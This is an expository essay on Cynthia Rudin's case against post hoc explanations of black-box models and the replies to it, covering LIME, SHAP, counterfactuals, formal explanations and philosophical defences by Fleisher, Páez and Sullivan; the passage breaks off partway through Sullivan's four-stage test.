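# The case against post hoc explanations of black box models, and the replies to it

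## Black boxes, post hoc explanations and interpretable models

A machine learning model is a formula that a computer fits to past cases and then applies to new ones. It takes in features, such as a defendant's age and number of earlier offences or the pixels of an X-ray, and returns a prediction, such as whether the defendant will be arrested again within two years. Courts, hospitals and lenders act on such predictions, and the people affected often cannot follow how the model reached them. Some researchers leave the model as it is and add a second procedure that explains it. Others build models that people can read from the start. Cynthia Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that where the stakes are high, people should build readable models instead of trying to explain unreadable ones.

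### Two kinds of black box

A black box is a model that people cannot follow, either because its formula is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin uses this definition, as does *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (Pedreschi, Giannotti and Guidotti, 2018). A researcher studying a complicated but open model at least knows which variables go into it and what form it has, but may not even be able to run a simple but secret model on a test case. Rudin thinks that COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use for bail and parole, is simple but secret, and that people could read it if its owner published it. She adds that a very simple secret formula would be easy to reverse-engineer, which gives the seller a reason to complicate it.

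The rule list printed in Rudin's article is an example of a model that anyone can read. An algorithm named CORELS learned it from criminal records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everybody else, and it has no other rules. A woman of 30 with two earlier offences can work out her prediction and see that two more offences would change it.

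Neural networks are at the other extreme. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, trained a deliberately small network to predict law students' first-year grades from three inputs, and even this network had 941 weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They said the leading networks of the time had more than ten million. Even if an owner kept nothing secret and printed out all ten million numbers, a reader would still not know why the network turned a given applicant down.

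### What makes a model interpretable

An interpretable model has a form constrained by its designers so that the people concerned can follow how it computes its own predictions. The appropriate constraint depends on the field, so Rudin declines to give a single definition. For tables of meaningful features, the usual constraint is sparsity (few features or few rules), since people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. Other fields may use monotonicity, so that predicted risk cannot fall as debt rises, or additivity, so that the model sums a separate contribution from each feature. Sparsity doesn't help with photographs, because a bird classifier that used only a few pixels would be no easier to understand.

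Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, write the general recipe as an optimisation problem:

$$\min_{f}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{Loss}(f,z_i)+C\cdot\text{InterpretabilityPenalty}(f)$$

subject to whatever hard constraints the field imposes. The sum measures how badly the model $f$ does on the $n$ training cases $z_i$. The penalty grows as the model gets harder to read, and $C$ sets how much error the designer will accept for the sake of readability. For a rule list the penalty is simply the number of rules. With $C$ at 0.01, the algorithm adds another rule only if the rule cuts the training error by at least one percentage point.

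This leaves the meaning of "interpretable" rather loose. Rudin describes a spectrum from models where one can see how all the variables act together to models whose output only has to rise with one of the variables. Whether an interpretable model exists for a task depends a good deal on how much of that spectrum one counts as interpretable.

### Explaining a model from outside

A post hoc explanation is an account of a black box's behaviour produced by a separate procedure, the explainer, after the model has been trained. An explainer that is itself a simple predictive model, fitted to imitate the black box, is called a surrogate. A post hoc explanation describes the model rather than the world. If a lender's model marks people down for late payments, the explanation should show this, but it does not establish whether late payers really default more often.

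Explanations can also be global or local. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all inputs, such as a single small decision tree fitted to all of a black box's predictions. A local explanation covers a single prediction, or inputs very close to it. Both can be correct even when they differ, because a feature that matters a great deal overall may not affect a particular prediction. The four methods below are all local in their basic form.

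**LIME.** The name stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, and the method comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. Suppose a classifier has sorted a message as being about atheism. LIME first re-describes the message in terms a person can use, here a list of which words are present. (For an image it uses patches of similar pixels.) It then makes many altered copies by deleting words at random, runs the black box on every copy and records the outputs. Each copy gets a weight according to how close it is to the original. Finally LIME fits a linear model $g$ to the outputs of the black box $f$, choosing it to minimise

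$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

where $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ is the same copy written as a list of present and absent words, and $\pi_x(z)$ is the closeness weight. A cap on the number of words in $g$ keeps the result short. What the user sees is a handful of words, each with a number for how strongly it pushed the prediction one way or the other.

In Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup example, the classifier was right on 94% of held-out messages, but the explanation showed that it relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. This is useful to know, and the accuracy figure did not reveal it. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the method has limits. If the black box is strongly non-linear even close to the case being explained, no linear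 model will fit it well there. And if a classifier labels a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tint, no list of image patches will show that.

**Shapley values and SHAP.** Shapley values are a device from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied them to features under the name SHAP, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still lists Shapley values among the most popular approaches to explainability. The share of feature $i$ in a prediction is

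$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is any group of them that leaves out $i$, and $f(S)$ is the expected prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. The bracket is the change in the expected prediction when feature $i$ is also known. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings of the features in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$. The formula therefore gives the average change in the expected prediction when feature $i$ is revealed, taken over every order in which the features could be revealed one at a time.

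Suppose a model uses two features, age and earlier offences, and its average predicted risk of arrest is 0.30. Knowing only a defendant's age raises the prediction to 0.50, knowing only the earlier offences raises it to 0.40, and knowing both raises it to 0.70. Age adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.25. The earlier offences add 0.10 or 0.20, so their Shapley value is 0.15. The two values sum to 0.40, the difference between this defendant's prediction and the average. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They prove that, among ways of dividing up a prediction, only Shapley values have this property and two others: an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's value never falls when the model changes to rely on it more.

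Calculating the values exactly can take too much computation, because the number of groups doubles with every feature, and thirty features give more than a billion. SHAP therefore estimates the values. One version uses a weighted linear regression, much as LIME does. Lundberg and Lee derive its weights from the theory, whereas LIME's inventors chose theirs by judgement. The estimates usually also treat the features as independent. When features are correlated, this means running the black box on combinations that hardly occur, such as an 18-year-old with fifteen earlier offences.

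**Saliency maps.** A feature attribution is an explanation that gives each input feature a number for its share in a prediction, so LIME and SHAP both produce them. A saliency map is a feature attribution for images, drawn as a heatmap over the pixels. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts with a model that scores an image for "dog" by a weighted sum of its pixels, where the size of each weight gives the importance of that pixel. Although a deep network is highly nonlinear, a weighted sum approximates it very close to a particular image, and the weights are the derivatives of the "dog" score with respect to each pixel. One backward pass through the network computes them all. The method plots their absolute values, using the largest of the three channels at each pixel of a colour image. Bright spots are pixels where a tiny change would move the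 score most. Since the map drops the sign, it does not show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score.

**Counterfactual explanations.** These give a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. The standard example is from Wachter and colleagues: an applicant with an income of £30,000 did not get a loan, and with £45,000 would have got it. To find such a change, they keep the trained model fixed and search for an altered input $x'$ that solves

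$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

where $x$ is the applicant's actual data, $y'$ is the outcome wanted and $d$ measures the distance between the two inputs. Raising $\lambda$ step by step forces the prediction towards $y'$, while the second term keeps the change small.

The results depend heavily on the choice of distance $d$. In the law-school data, Wachter and colleagues first used ordinary squared distance and fixed each student's race at one of its two values. The search then produced a grade-point average of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another. They switched to a distance that scales each feature by its typical spread and favours changing few features at once. This gave usable statements, for instance that a student would have had an average predicted grade if their admission test score had been 34. For both black students in the sample, the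 suggested change included being white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. However, they point out that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race made no difference.

### Matching outputs and describing the computation

A surrogate's output agreement is the share of cases in which it gives the same prediction as the black box. An explanation's faithfulness is how correctly it describes what the black box computes. A surrogate can have high output agreement without being faithful. Suppose a lender's model uses only income, and the lender's high earners all live north of the river while its other customers all live south of it. A surrogate that uses only the address will match the model on every customer, so its output agreement is 100%, but it describes the model incorrectly. Rudin suspects that something like this happened when journalists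 analysed COMPAS.

The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Ribeiro and colleagues use "local fidelity" for a local form of output agreement, meaning how closely the outputs match near one case, and measure it with the sum given above. Local accuracy in SHAP also concerns only outputs. It requires the values assigned to the features to add up to the model's prediction, but they would still do so if they were shuffled among the features.

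Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a separate model meant to replicate most of the black box's behaviour. Saliency maps and counterfactuals fit this usage awkwardly, because they make no predictions and so have no rate of agreement with the black box. Counterfactuals are easier to check than other post hoc explanations, since anyone with access to the model can run it on the changed input. Rudin raises a different objection to them in an appendix. She argues that the useful counterfactual is the one the person can most easily act on, and the lender seldom knows whether an applicant would find it easier to pay off a debt or to get a better-paid job.

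### Rudin's article and its scope

Rudin, of Duke University, first made the argument in "Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High Stakes Decisions", a paper presented at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2018. The full article appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in May 2019. Its title is more sweeping than its text, in which Rudin writes that the article is mainly relevant to high-stakes decisions and troubleshooting. She regards these as the two main reasons for wanting an interpretable or explainable model at all. Even in high-stakes work, she accepts black boxes as an intermediate step, for example to find out what accuracy is attainable. Two years later, Rudin and colleagues added that interpretability is probably unnecessary for advertising, or where a person can check and correct the output afterwards, as when software outlines the chambers of the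 heart on a scan.

Within that scope she makes five complaints, some of them about explanations and some about using a black box in the first place:

1. It is a myth that a model must give up accuracy to be interpretable.
2. Post hoc explanations are not faithful to what the black box computes, and one that was completely faithful would make the black box superfluous.
3. Even a correct explanation often leaves out so much that it makes no sense, as when a saliency map marks a region of an image but not what the network does with it.
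4. Black boxes combine badly with information from outside the database, because a judge who knows a further fact about a case cannot tell how far it should move the score.
5. A black box with an explainer attached makes the path to a decision overly complicated, with more room for human error and two models to troubleshoot where there was one.

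## The argument that a fully faithful explanation would replace the model

The second complaint on Rudin's list is that explanations "must be wrong". She aims it at every explainer, including those that nobody has invented yet, so it doesn't depend on how well present methods perform. She gives the argument in two short paragraphs. Split into steps, it goes as follows:

1. An explanation of a black box is a second model that tries to reproduce the black box's predictions.
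2. Either the explanation matches what the black box computes on every input, or it does not.
3. If it matches everywhere, it equals the black box. People can read the explanation, so they could use it alone and would not need the black box.
4. If it fails to match somewhere, it is wrong about those inputs.
5. So any explanation of a model that people really need explained is wrong somewhere.
6. People who cannot tell whether an explanation is correct cannot trust it, and so cannot trust the black box either.

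A model small enough to check by hand is useful for testing these steps. Suppose it has two inputs, a defendant's age and number of prior offences. It predicts arrest for anyone with three or more priors, and for anyone under 21 with at least one. Its owner keeps the formula secret, so it is a black box to the court. An analyst collects 100 of its predictions and fits a surrogate with a single rule, which predicts arrest only for people with three or more priors. The surrogate matches the black box in 90 cases. In the other ten, which all involve people under 21 with one or two priors, the black box predicts arrest and the surrogate does not.

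### When the explanation equals the model

If the analyst adds a second rule for people under 21, the surrogate matches the black box for every possible defendant. The court could then print the two rules and cancel its contract with the model's owner. So step 3 holds in this case, although "equal" can mean two things.

Suppose the owner's software adds one point for each prior and two for being under 21, and predicts arrest at three points or more. A 19-year-old with one prior reaches three points, and a 30-year-old needs three priors to get there. The points and the two rules give the same prediction for everybody, but in different ways. Either could replace the other, because a replacement has to produce the same outputs but doesn't have to describe how the software reached them. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, found that much of the research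 on faithfulness assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process, an assumption to which the points and the rules are a counterexample.

Step 3 also requires that people can read the explanation. A second copy of a network with ten million weights would match the first on every input but would not explain it. There may be no short formula that matches such a network on every input, and in that case any surrogate short enough to read will differ from the network on some inputs. This part of the argument seems right for explanations that are surrogates.

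### The 90% argument

Rudin illustrates step 6 with a surrogate that agrees with its black box 90% of the time. She argues that such a surrogate is wrong 10% of the time, and that one cannot trust the explanations if a tenth of them are incorrect.

But the ten errors in the example are easy to find. For a 19-year-old with one prior, the black box predicts an arrest and the surrogate's rule predicts none. The court needs no special access to see this mismatch, since it already has the black box's prediction for that person. The mismatch shows that the surrogate does not explain this case, so the court can set the explanation aside. An agreement rate of 90% would be much more worrying if nobody could tell in which cases the surrogate was wrong.

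Comparing outputs does not help with a 30-year-old who has two priors. Both models predict no arrest, so she counts among the 90 successes. A reader of the surrogate would conclude that she has fewer than three priors and that her age made no difference. In fact, the black box would have predicted arrest if she had been 20. To discover this, someone has to think of changing her age and then run the black box on the altered record. That is easy with two inputs but harder with COMPAS, which Rudin says has more than 130 factors, and correlations between them make the search harder still.

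The 90% figure makes disagreements between the surrogate and the model look more dangerous than they are, because people can catch them one at a time. It also counts every agreement as a correct explanation, although Rudin warns in the same section that a surrogate can match a model's outputs for the wrong reasons. Her case would be stronger if it rested on that warning and left out the percentage.

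The step from distrusting the explanation to distrusting the black box is weaker. If the owner can show that the model predicted well in thousands of later cases, a bad surrogate doesn't change that record. The inference holds only for people who trust the model because of the explanation, such as a judge who relies on a score because the accompanying explanation sounds sensible.

### Who falls into the other 10%

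An average can also hide errors that are concentrated in one group. Suppose 20 of the 100 defendants are under 21. The surrogate then agrees with the black box for 50% of the younger defendants and 100% of the older ones. If four of the younger and sixteen of the older defendants have three or more priors, the surrogate predicts arrest for 20% of each group and so looks neutral about age. The black box predicts arrest for 70% of the younger group and 20% of the older. An auditor who judged the black box by its surrogate would miss this difference.

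Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* that this holds for any comparison of two groups. If a missed arrest counts as an error of −1, the difference between the surrogate's average errors for the two groups equals the amount by which it misstates the gap in the black box's predictions. In the example the averages are −0.5 and 0, so the surrogate hides a gap of 50 percentage points.

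They also measured such differences in practice. They trained a neural network and a logistic regression on each of four datasets and explained them with LIME, SHAP and two global surrogates (a small decision tree and an additive model). For the neural networks, the table shows how far output agreement for the worst-served group fell below the average, in percentage points.

| Prediction | Groups | LIME | Additive model | Decision tree |
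|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 | Sex (2) | 6.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Student passes the bar exam | Race (5) | 21.4 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| Patient dies in intensive care | Sex (2) | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Defendant reoffends | Race (2) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The bar exam figures are bad, and the overall agreement for the local explainers, which was above 85%, would have hidden them. On the recidivism data, which come from the field Rudin writes about most, agreement for the two racial groups never differed by more than 2.4 points. The problem clearly exists, but its size depends heavily on the data and the explainer, and the group with the lowest agreement was not always the minority.

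SHAP had no gaps when it used every feature, because its values always add up to the model's prediction. Gaps appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues limited the explanation to fewer features, as people reading it usually prefer. Retraining LIME with extra weight on the cases it got wrong narrowed the gaps on three datasets but not on the recidivism data.

### Statements that are true of the model and do not replace it

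An explanation can be true but incomplete, a possibility that step 2 omits by allowing only a complete match or an error. In the example, the model predicts arrest for anyone with three priors, whatever their age. That statement is true of every defendant it covers, including ones the analyst has never seen, but it cannot replace the model because it gives no prediction for a person with one prior.

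Rudin could answer that a statement about people with three priors is not an "explanation" by her definition, since it does not replicate most of the model's behaviour. On that definition her conclusion holds, but it shows only that readable surrogates of unreadable models must be wrong somewhere. This is much narrower than "explanations must be wrong", and it does not apply to other post hoc explanations. She could also turn to her third complaint, that a correct explanation may leave out too much to be useful. That complaint is often fair, but it has to be justified case by case.

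Jacovi and Goldberg's version of the claim has the same difficulty. They argue that an interpretation approximates the model's reasoning, so it loses information by definition, and that by the pigeonhole principle the interpretation and the reasoning will differ on some inputs. The pigeonhole principle is that if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole contains at least two pigeons. There are more possible models than short explanations, so some explanations must fit several models. That doesn't make such an explanation false of any of them. The sentence about three priors loses information because it doesn't distinguish the black box from the one-rule surrogate, but it is true of both.

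### Explanations with a guarantee

A branch of computer science known as formal explainability looks for true partial statements of this kind and proves that they hold. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, showed how to do it for neural networks. An abductive explanation of a prediction is a set of features whose values guarantee that prediction, whatever values the other features take. In the notation of Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, who call it a sufficient reason, a set $S$ explains the prediction for a person $x$ if

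$$f(x_S;\,z_{\bar S})=f(x)\quad\text{for every possible input } z$$

The left side is the model's output for a mixed case that takes the features in $S$ from $x$ and the rest from $z$. The set of all features always meets the condition, so the interesting explanations are minimal ones, which lose the guarantee if any feature is removed. Logicians call them prime implicants. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) explains that they are implicants because they necessarily imply the classification, and prime because no smaller part of them does.

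The method of Ignatiev and colleagues starts with all of a person's features fixed and frees them one at a time, leaving a feature free if the prediction cannot change and fixing it again if it can. For the 19-year-old with three priors, no other age would change the prediction, so age stays free. Freeing the priors could change it, so the explanation is "three priors". For the 30-year-old with two priors, freeing age could change the prediction, because the model would predict arrest if she were 19. Freeing the priors could change it too. Her explanation is therefore "aged 30 with two priors", which shows the role of age that the surrogate hid.

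Trying every possible value is infeasible for a real network, so the method translates the network into a set of constraints, with a yes-or-no variable for whether each unit is active. A solver then uses logic to find a case that breaks the guarantee or prove that none exists. This requires the model's full formula, whereas LIME needs only its outputs. The owner of a secret model or an auditor with access could therefore produce such explanations, but a defendant could not.

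In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) used the same method to test another explainer, Anchor, which explains predictions with if-then rules. They trained a simple model to classify animals, and it labelled a pit viper a reptile. Anchor's rule was that an animal with no hair, milk, teeth or fins is a reptile. A toad in the same dataset fits the rule, but the model labels it an amphibian. The explanation guaranteed to hold for every possible input had six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. On two of their five datasets, more than 99% of Anchor's rules failed for some possible input, and on two others more than 80% did.

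This test is harsh because a single counterexample disproves a rule, Anchor aims for high precision rather than certainty, and the inputs it covers include animals that could not exist. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) describes a fairer test, which uses background knowledge to exclude impossible inputs. Even then, LIME, SHAP and Anchor each gave some incorrect explanations on most datasets.

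### What the guarantee costs

Computing time is no obstacle for small networks. Ignatiev and colleagues used datasets with 9 to 32 features and networks with a single layer of 10 to 20 hidden units, and their better solver took less than a second on average to produce an explanation. Length was more of a problem, because the explanations kept about 60% of the features on average and sometimes kept all of them. For images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels, an explanation took about 53 seconds to compute and kept 64% of the pixels, or roughly 500. Such an explanation is correct, since those pixels provably fix the prediction, but it is too long for anyone to take in.

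A minimal explanation need not be the shortest one, because releasing the features in a different order can give a different result. On three of the twelve small datasets, the search for the shortest explanations did not finish within the limit of half an hour per dataset. On the digits, it did not finish a single image within an hour. The choice between explanations is not always obvious either. When the method removed pixels starting from the top left corner, it kept the bottom of the image, which Ignatiev and colleagues admit gives users no reasonable hint of why the network read the digit as it did. Bassan and colleagues prove that the number of minimal explanations for a single prediction can grow almost as fast as $2^n$, where $n$ is the number of features.

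They also work out how hard it is to compute explanations for three types of model:

| Task | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether given features guarantee one prediction | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Find the smallest set that guarantees one prediction | NP-complete | polynomial | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |
| Find the smallest set that settles every prediction | polynomial | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

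Computers can do a polynomial task in reasonable time as the model grows. For NP-complete and coNP-complete tasks, every known method takes exponential time in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe no better method exists. Tasks in the $\Sigma_2^P$ class are probably harder still. For a neural network, even checking one set of features means ruling out every combination of values for the others, and finding the smallest set can mean repeating that check for exponentially many candidates.

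Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, takes these results to give Rudin's criticism formal support, because they rule out strong guarantees except in highly restricted cases. This overstates the theorems, which concern the worst-case time needed to find an explanation. They do not show that true explanations don't exist, and explanations for the small networks above were found within a second. The theorems also do not separate interpretable models from black boxes. Finding the smallest explanation of a single prediction is NP-complete even for decision trees, a standard example of an interpretable model, though this hardly matters for a tree small enough to print on a page. The results do support a claim about computing time, which is certainly high for large networks.

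Later work has somewhat reduced the time needed to compute faithful explanations. VeriX, a widely used method, runs one solver query per feature, so an image of 50 by 50 pixels requires 2,500 queries. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) reports using a network with only two layers of 50 units for its comparison with VeriX, to reduce the number of time-outs. In *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026), the first solver took hours to compute explanations, so a second version used a different type of solver.

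Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, went further and produced formal explanations for a ResNet, a deep image network, on small colour photographs, where exact methods are impractical. They replace exact answers with bounds that overestimate how far the network's output can move. The guarantee remains valid, but the explanation may include features it doesn't need. The bounds also let them safely drop many features from the explanation at once. Testing each feature separately would not justify this, because two features can each be irrelevant alone but decisive together.

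Their guarantee covers only inputs close to the original, such as images in which no pixel changes by more than a small amount. This is a real concession, because if age may vary by only two years in the court example, two priors are enough to guarantee the 30-year-old's prediction, and her age disappears from the explanation again.

Another way to shorten explanations is to accept a high probability instead of certainty. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023) do this in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* because they see the length of abductive explanations as a drawback for human decision-makers. Computing probabilistic explanations exactly is unrealistic in most cases, so they offer approximations. Such explanations partly bring back the 90% problem, since they may fail for some inputs that they appear to cover.

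### Faithful to what, and to what degree

Whether an explanation is wrong also depends on what it is supposed to describe. Suppose the black box's rule for people under 21 came from a quirk in its training data, and young people with one prior are no more likely to be arrested than older people with one prior. The one-rule surrogate would describe the world fairly well even though it misdescribes the model. Rudin judges an explanation against what the original model computes. Oh distinguishes understanding a model from understanding the phenomenon it predicts, and argues that in science the relation between explanation and phenomenon matters most. On this view, a validated approximation can be worth having even if it misses some of the model's behaviour.

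Oh acknowledges that this defence covers only accessible models that help scientists make discoveries, not proprietary ones. A biologist can use the laboratory to test an idea suggested by an explanation. But a defendant wants to know why this model gave this score, and an explanation that is right about crime but wrong about the model answers that question incorrectly. Rudin's standard is therefore the right one for the high-stakes decisions that concern her. Whether a deliberate distortion can still help people understand a model is a separate question.

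Jacovi and Goldberg accept that perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable, and conclude that researchers should stop treating faithfulness as all or nothing. They complain that many papers find a counterexample to some method and declare the method unfaithful, which is unproductive if every method will fail such a test. They would rather know when an explanation is faithful enough to use. They suggest grading faithfulness by model and task, since a method may work for film reviews and fail for question answering, or by region of the input space, down to single inputs.

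They want the same tests for interpretable models. They write that a model's inherent interpretability is only a claim until someone has checked it, and they cite attention mechanisms, parts of a language model that weight the words of its input. Researchers had presented these weights as built-in explanations, but later studies cast doubt on them. The warning has little force against a printed rule list, where the text is the whole computation, but it matters more for models that display one readable part of a larger calculation.

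In the court example, grading the surrogate by region describes it better than the average of 90% agreement. The surrogate matches the black box exactly for defendants aged 21 and over, because the black box's predictions for that group depend only on whether a person has three priors. It is unreliable for those under 21. Adding the age limit also makes the surrogate's reason for the 30-year-old with two priors true, since the reason no longer implies anything about what would have happened to her at 20. The boundary between regions can be difficult to find. The analyst here could spot it from ten errors that all involved young people, but a model with a hundred inputs may have many such boundaries, and Jacovi and Goldberg leave the field to work out how to measure faithfulness on either scale.

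## Whether a distorted explanation can still give understanding

An explanation that misdescribes a model in some region may still help people understand it, or it may only make them feel that they do. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) took the second view in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, a policy article in *Science*. They called post hoc explanations rationalizations because an algorithm produces them after the prediction, and the reason given need not be the real one or have any causal connection with the prediction. Interpretable models avoid this problem because the function that generates the output also supplies the explanation. People who read a rationalization are likely to think wrongly that they understand the model better, which the article called "ersatz understanding". Babic, Gerke and colleagues were arguing against any rule requiring explanations of medical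 AI. Many devices that American regulators have cleared are black boxes, so at present such a rule would mean post hoc explanations.

In the court example from the previous section, the 30-year-old with two priors would feel better informed after reading the one-rule surrogate, but she would be wrong about the role of her age.

### Fleisher's reply

The philosopher Will Fleisher answered this objection in 2022. He first restated it as an argument:

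1. The explainer's model computes a different function from the black box.
2. It represents the black box with imperfect accuracy.
3. An explanation with both of these faults probably gives no significant degree of understanding.
4. So post hoc explanations give no significant degree of understanding.

This conclusion is weaker than the charge of ersatz understanding, so it is easier to defend, but it would still make explainers useless for their purpose. Fleisher accepts the first two steps of the argument. He accepts the second partly because a readable model that matched the black box perfectly would replace the black box. He rejects the third step because scientists regularly gain understanding from models with both faults.

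On his practical account, a person understands why something happened if she accepts an explanation that contains information about the relevant causal patterns, and if she can use that information. A causal pattern is a regularity, possibly with exceptions, in what happens when somebody changes one thing and leaves the others alone. Understanding comes in degrees. A student who learns Newtonian mechanics partly understands why objects fall, though less well than a physicist who works on relativity.

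By this standard, the one-rule surrogate gives the court some understanding. The court can correctly work out how another prior offence would change the prediction for any defendant aged 21 or over, but for a 19-year-old it would be wrong about the effect of the first offence.

### What the ideal gas law gets right

An idealization is a deliberate distortion in a scientific model that makes the thing modelled easier to understand. The standard example is the ideal gas law, $PV=nRT$, which relates the pressure $P$, volume $V$ and temperature $T$ of an amount $n$ of gas, with $R$ a constant. It treats molecules as if they took up no space and did not attract one another. Real molecules do both, and the van der Waals equation allows for it:

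$$\left(P+\frac{an^2}{V^2}\right)(V-nb)=nRT$$

Here $a$ reflects how strongly the molecules attract one another and $b$ how much space they occupy. Setting both to zero gives the ideal gas law. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in a 25-litre container, the ideal law gives a pressure of 0.985 atmospheres and the van der Waals equation gives 0.981, so the false assumption that both are zero makes little difference. In a quarter-litre container, the two equations give 98 and 61 atmospheres, so the same assumption causes a large error.

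A good idealization therefore distorts only what makes almost no difference to the result, and its users know when that stops being true. The ideal gas law falsely assumes that molecules don't interact, but at low pressure it is right about how pressure depends on volume and temperature. Physicists can check this without the false assumption. Sullivan (2024) points out in *SIDEs* (short for "separating idealization from deceptive explanations") that they can derive a longer, more accurate equation and see that its extra terms become almost zero. She thinks the short equation even has an advantage, because it makes clear that the interactions don't matter at low pressure.

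Sullivan's example of a bad idealization is a nitrogen pollution model that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021. To save computation, the model let nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. As a result, it attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the assumption later had to be dropped. All idealizations are false in some way, but this one distorted what people wanted to learn from the model, which was how much each source contributed.

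Fleisher argues that LIME resembles the ideal gas law. LIME's distortions make its linear model simple enough to follow, since a person could compute the equation with pen and paper. They also show which factors make no difference. The gas law sets molecular interactions to zero, and LIME does much the same when it greys out the parts of a photograph that did not affect the label.

Some distortions go further and remove influences that do matter, so that one pattern stands out. Fleisher's example is the vampire bat, which will feed a neighbour that has failed to find blood. Biologists explain this with a game in which two players meet repeatedly and sharing benefits them in the long run. Their model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Both assumptions are far from true of bats, but they remove the effects of chance and make the benefit of returning favours easier to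 see. LIME similarly ignores large changes to the input. A loan applicant may learn more from the effect of a small rise in income than from that of a completely different financial history.

Fleisher concedes that simplicity alone proves little, because anyone can write down a simple false model. He treats these three features as evidence of a good idealization only when the model also predicts well.

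The comparison with the gas law is weakest for the features that LIME sets to zero. A physicist knows that molecules attract one another, and so understands that the gas law sets this attraction to zero because it is negligible under the conditions where the law is used. A reader of LIME's output usually lacks comparable knowledge of the model. LIME also limits the number of features it reports, so the reader can't tell from the output whether a missing feature made no difference or ranked just below the cutoff.

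Fleisher also considers how anyone could know that an explanation is more than a plausible story, given that nobody understands the black box itself. He replies that scientists are in the same position with bats and subatomic particles, and judge their models by how well the models predict. His case may be stronger than this comparison suggests, because an analyst with access to a black box can test an explanation on as many altered inputs as she likes, while nobody can rerun the evolution of bats. Fleisher admits that LIME and SHAP often identify different features as most important, and that successful uses may currently be rare, but he claims only that there is no reason in principle why explainers must fail.

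### Páez on maps and proxy models

Páez had already made a similar case in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019). Philosophers of science traditionally require an explanation to be true, and Páez thinks explanations of most black boxes can't meet this requirement. He proposes that researchers aim instead for understanding, which can rest partly on falsehoods. A subway map helps passengers understand the network better by changing the distances between stations and the course of the tunnels, but it must still show the right lines, stations and interchanges.

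Many philosophers accept that a distorted explanation can give understanding of a whole system, such as a subway, but deny that it can do so for a single event. For example, if faulty wiring burned down a house and the owner blames vandals, he does not understand why it burned down. Páez answers that this case is too simple. An engineer who explains the collapse of a bridge with Newtonian physics understands it, even though the theory is strictly false.

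Both judgements seem right. Newton's theory gets the forces on a bridge wrong by too little to matter, whereas the owner of the house has the wrong cause. An explanation that attributes a prediction to a feature the model never used also gives the wrong cause, like the story about the vandals, so it can't be defended as an idealization.

Páez says a good surrogate must fit the black box accurately and reliably enough for its purpose, come with sufficient information about its limits, and be understandable to its intended users. He notes that almost nobody had studied the third condition with a varied group of people, and that existing experiments had mostly ignored how long an explanation takes to understand.

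Páez's defence does not cover LIME, the method Fleisher chose as his main example. Páez classes LIME with the "functional" methods, which vary the input and record the output without examining how the model gets from one to the other. He thinks this gives a weak basis for predicting what the model would do in new cases, particularly when the data start to differ from its training data. By contrast, *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that functional understanding is worth having and can help clinicians.

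It is hard to see why Páez judges surrogates that cover the whole model so much more favorably than local ones such as LIME. An analyst who fits a decision tree to a black box's predictions uses only inputs and outputs, as LIME does. The tree covers more cases than a LIME explanation, but it gives no better evidence of how the black box reaches its predictions.

### Sullivan's test

Sullivan agrees with Fleisher that falsehood alone is no fault. Her complaint is that he shows what explainers aim at and stops short of asking whether they succeed. She proposes checking an explanation in four stages:

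1. **Purpose.** What is the explanation for, and what do people need to know about the model for that purpose?
2. **Practice.** Which kind of idealization does the method use, and why does that kind suit the purpose?
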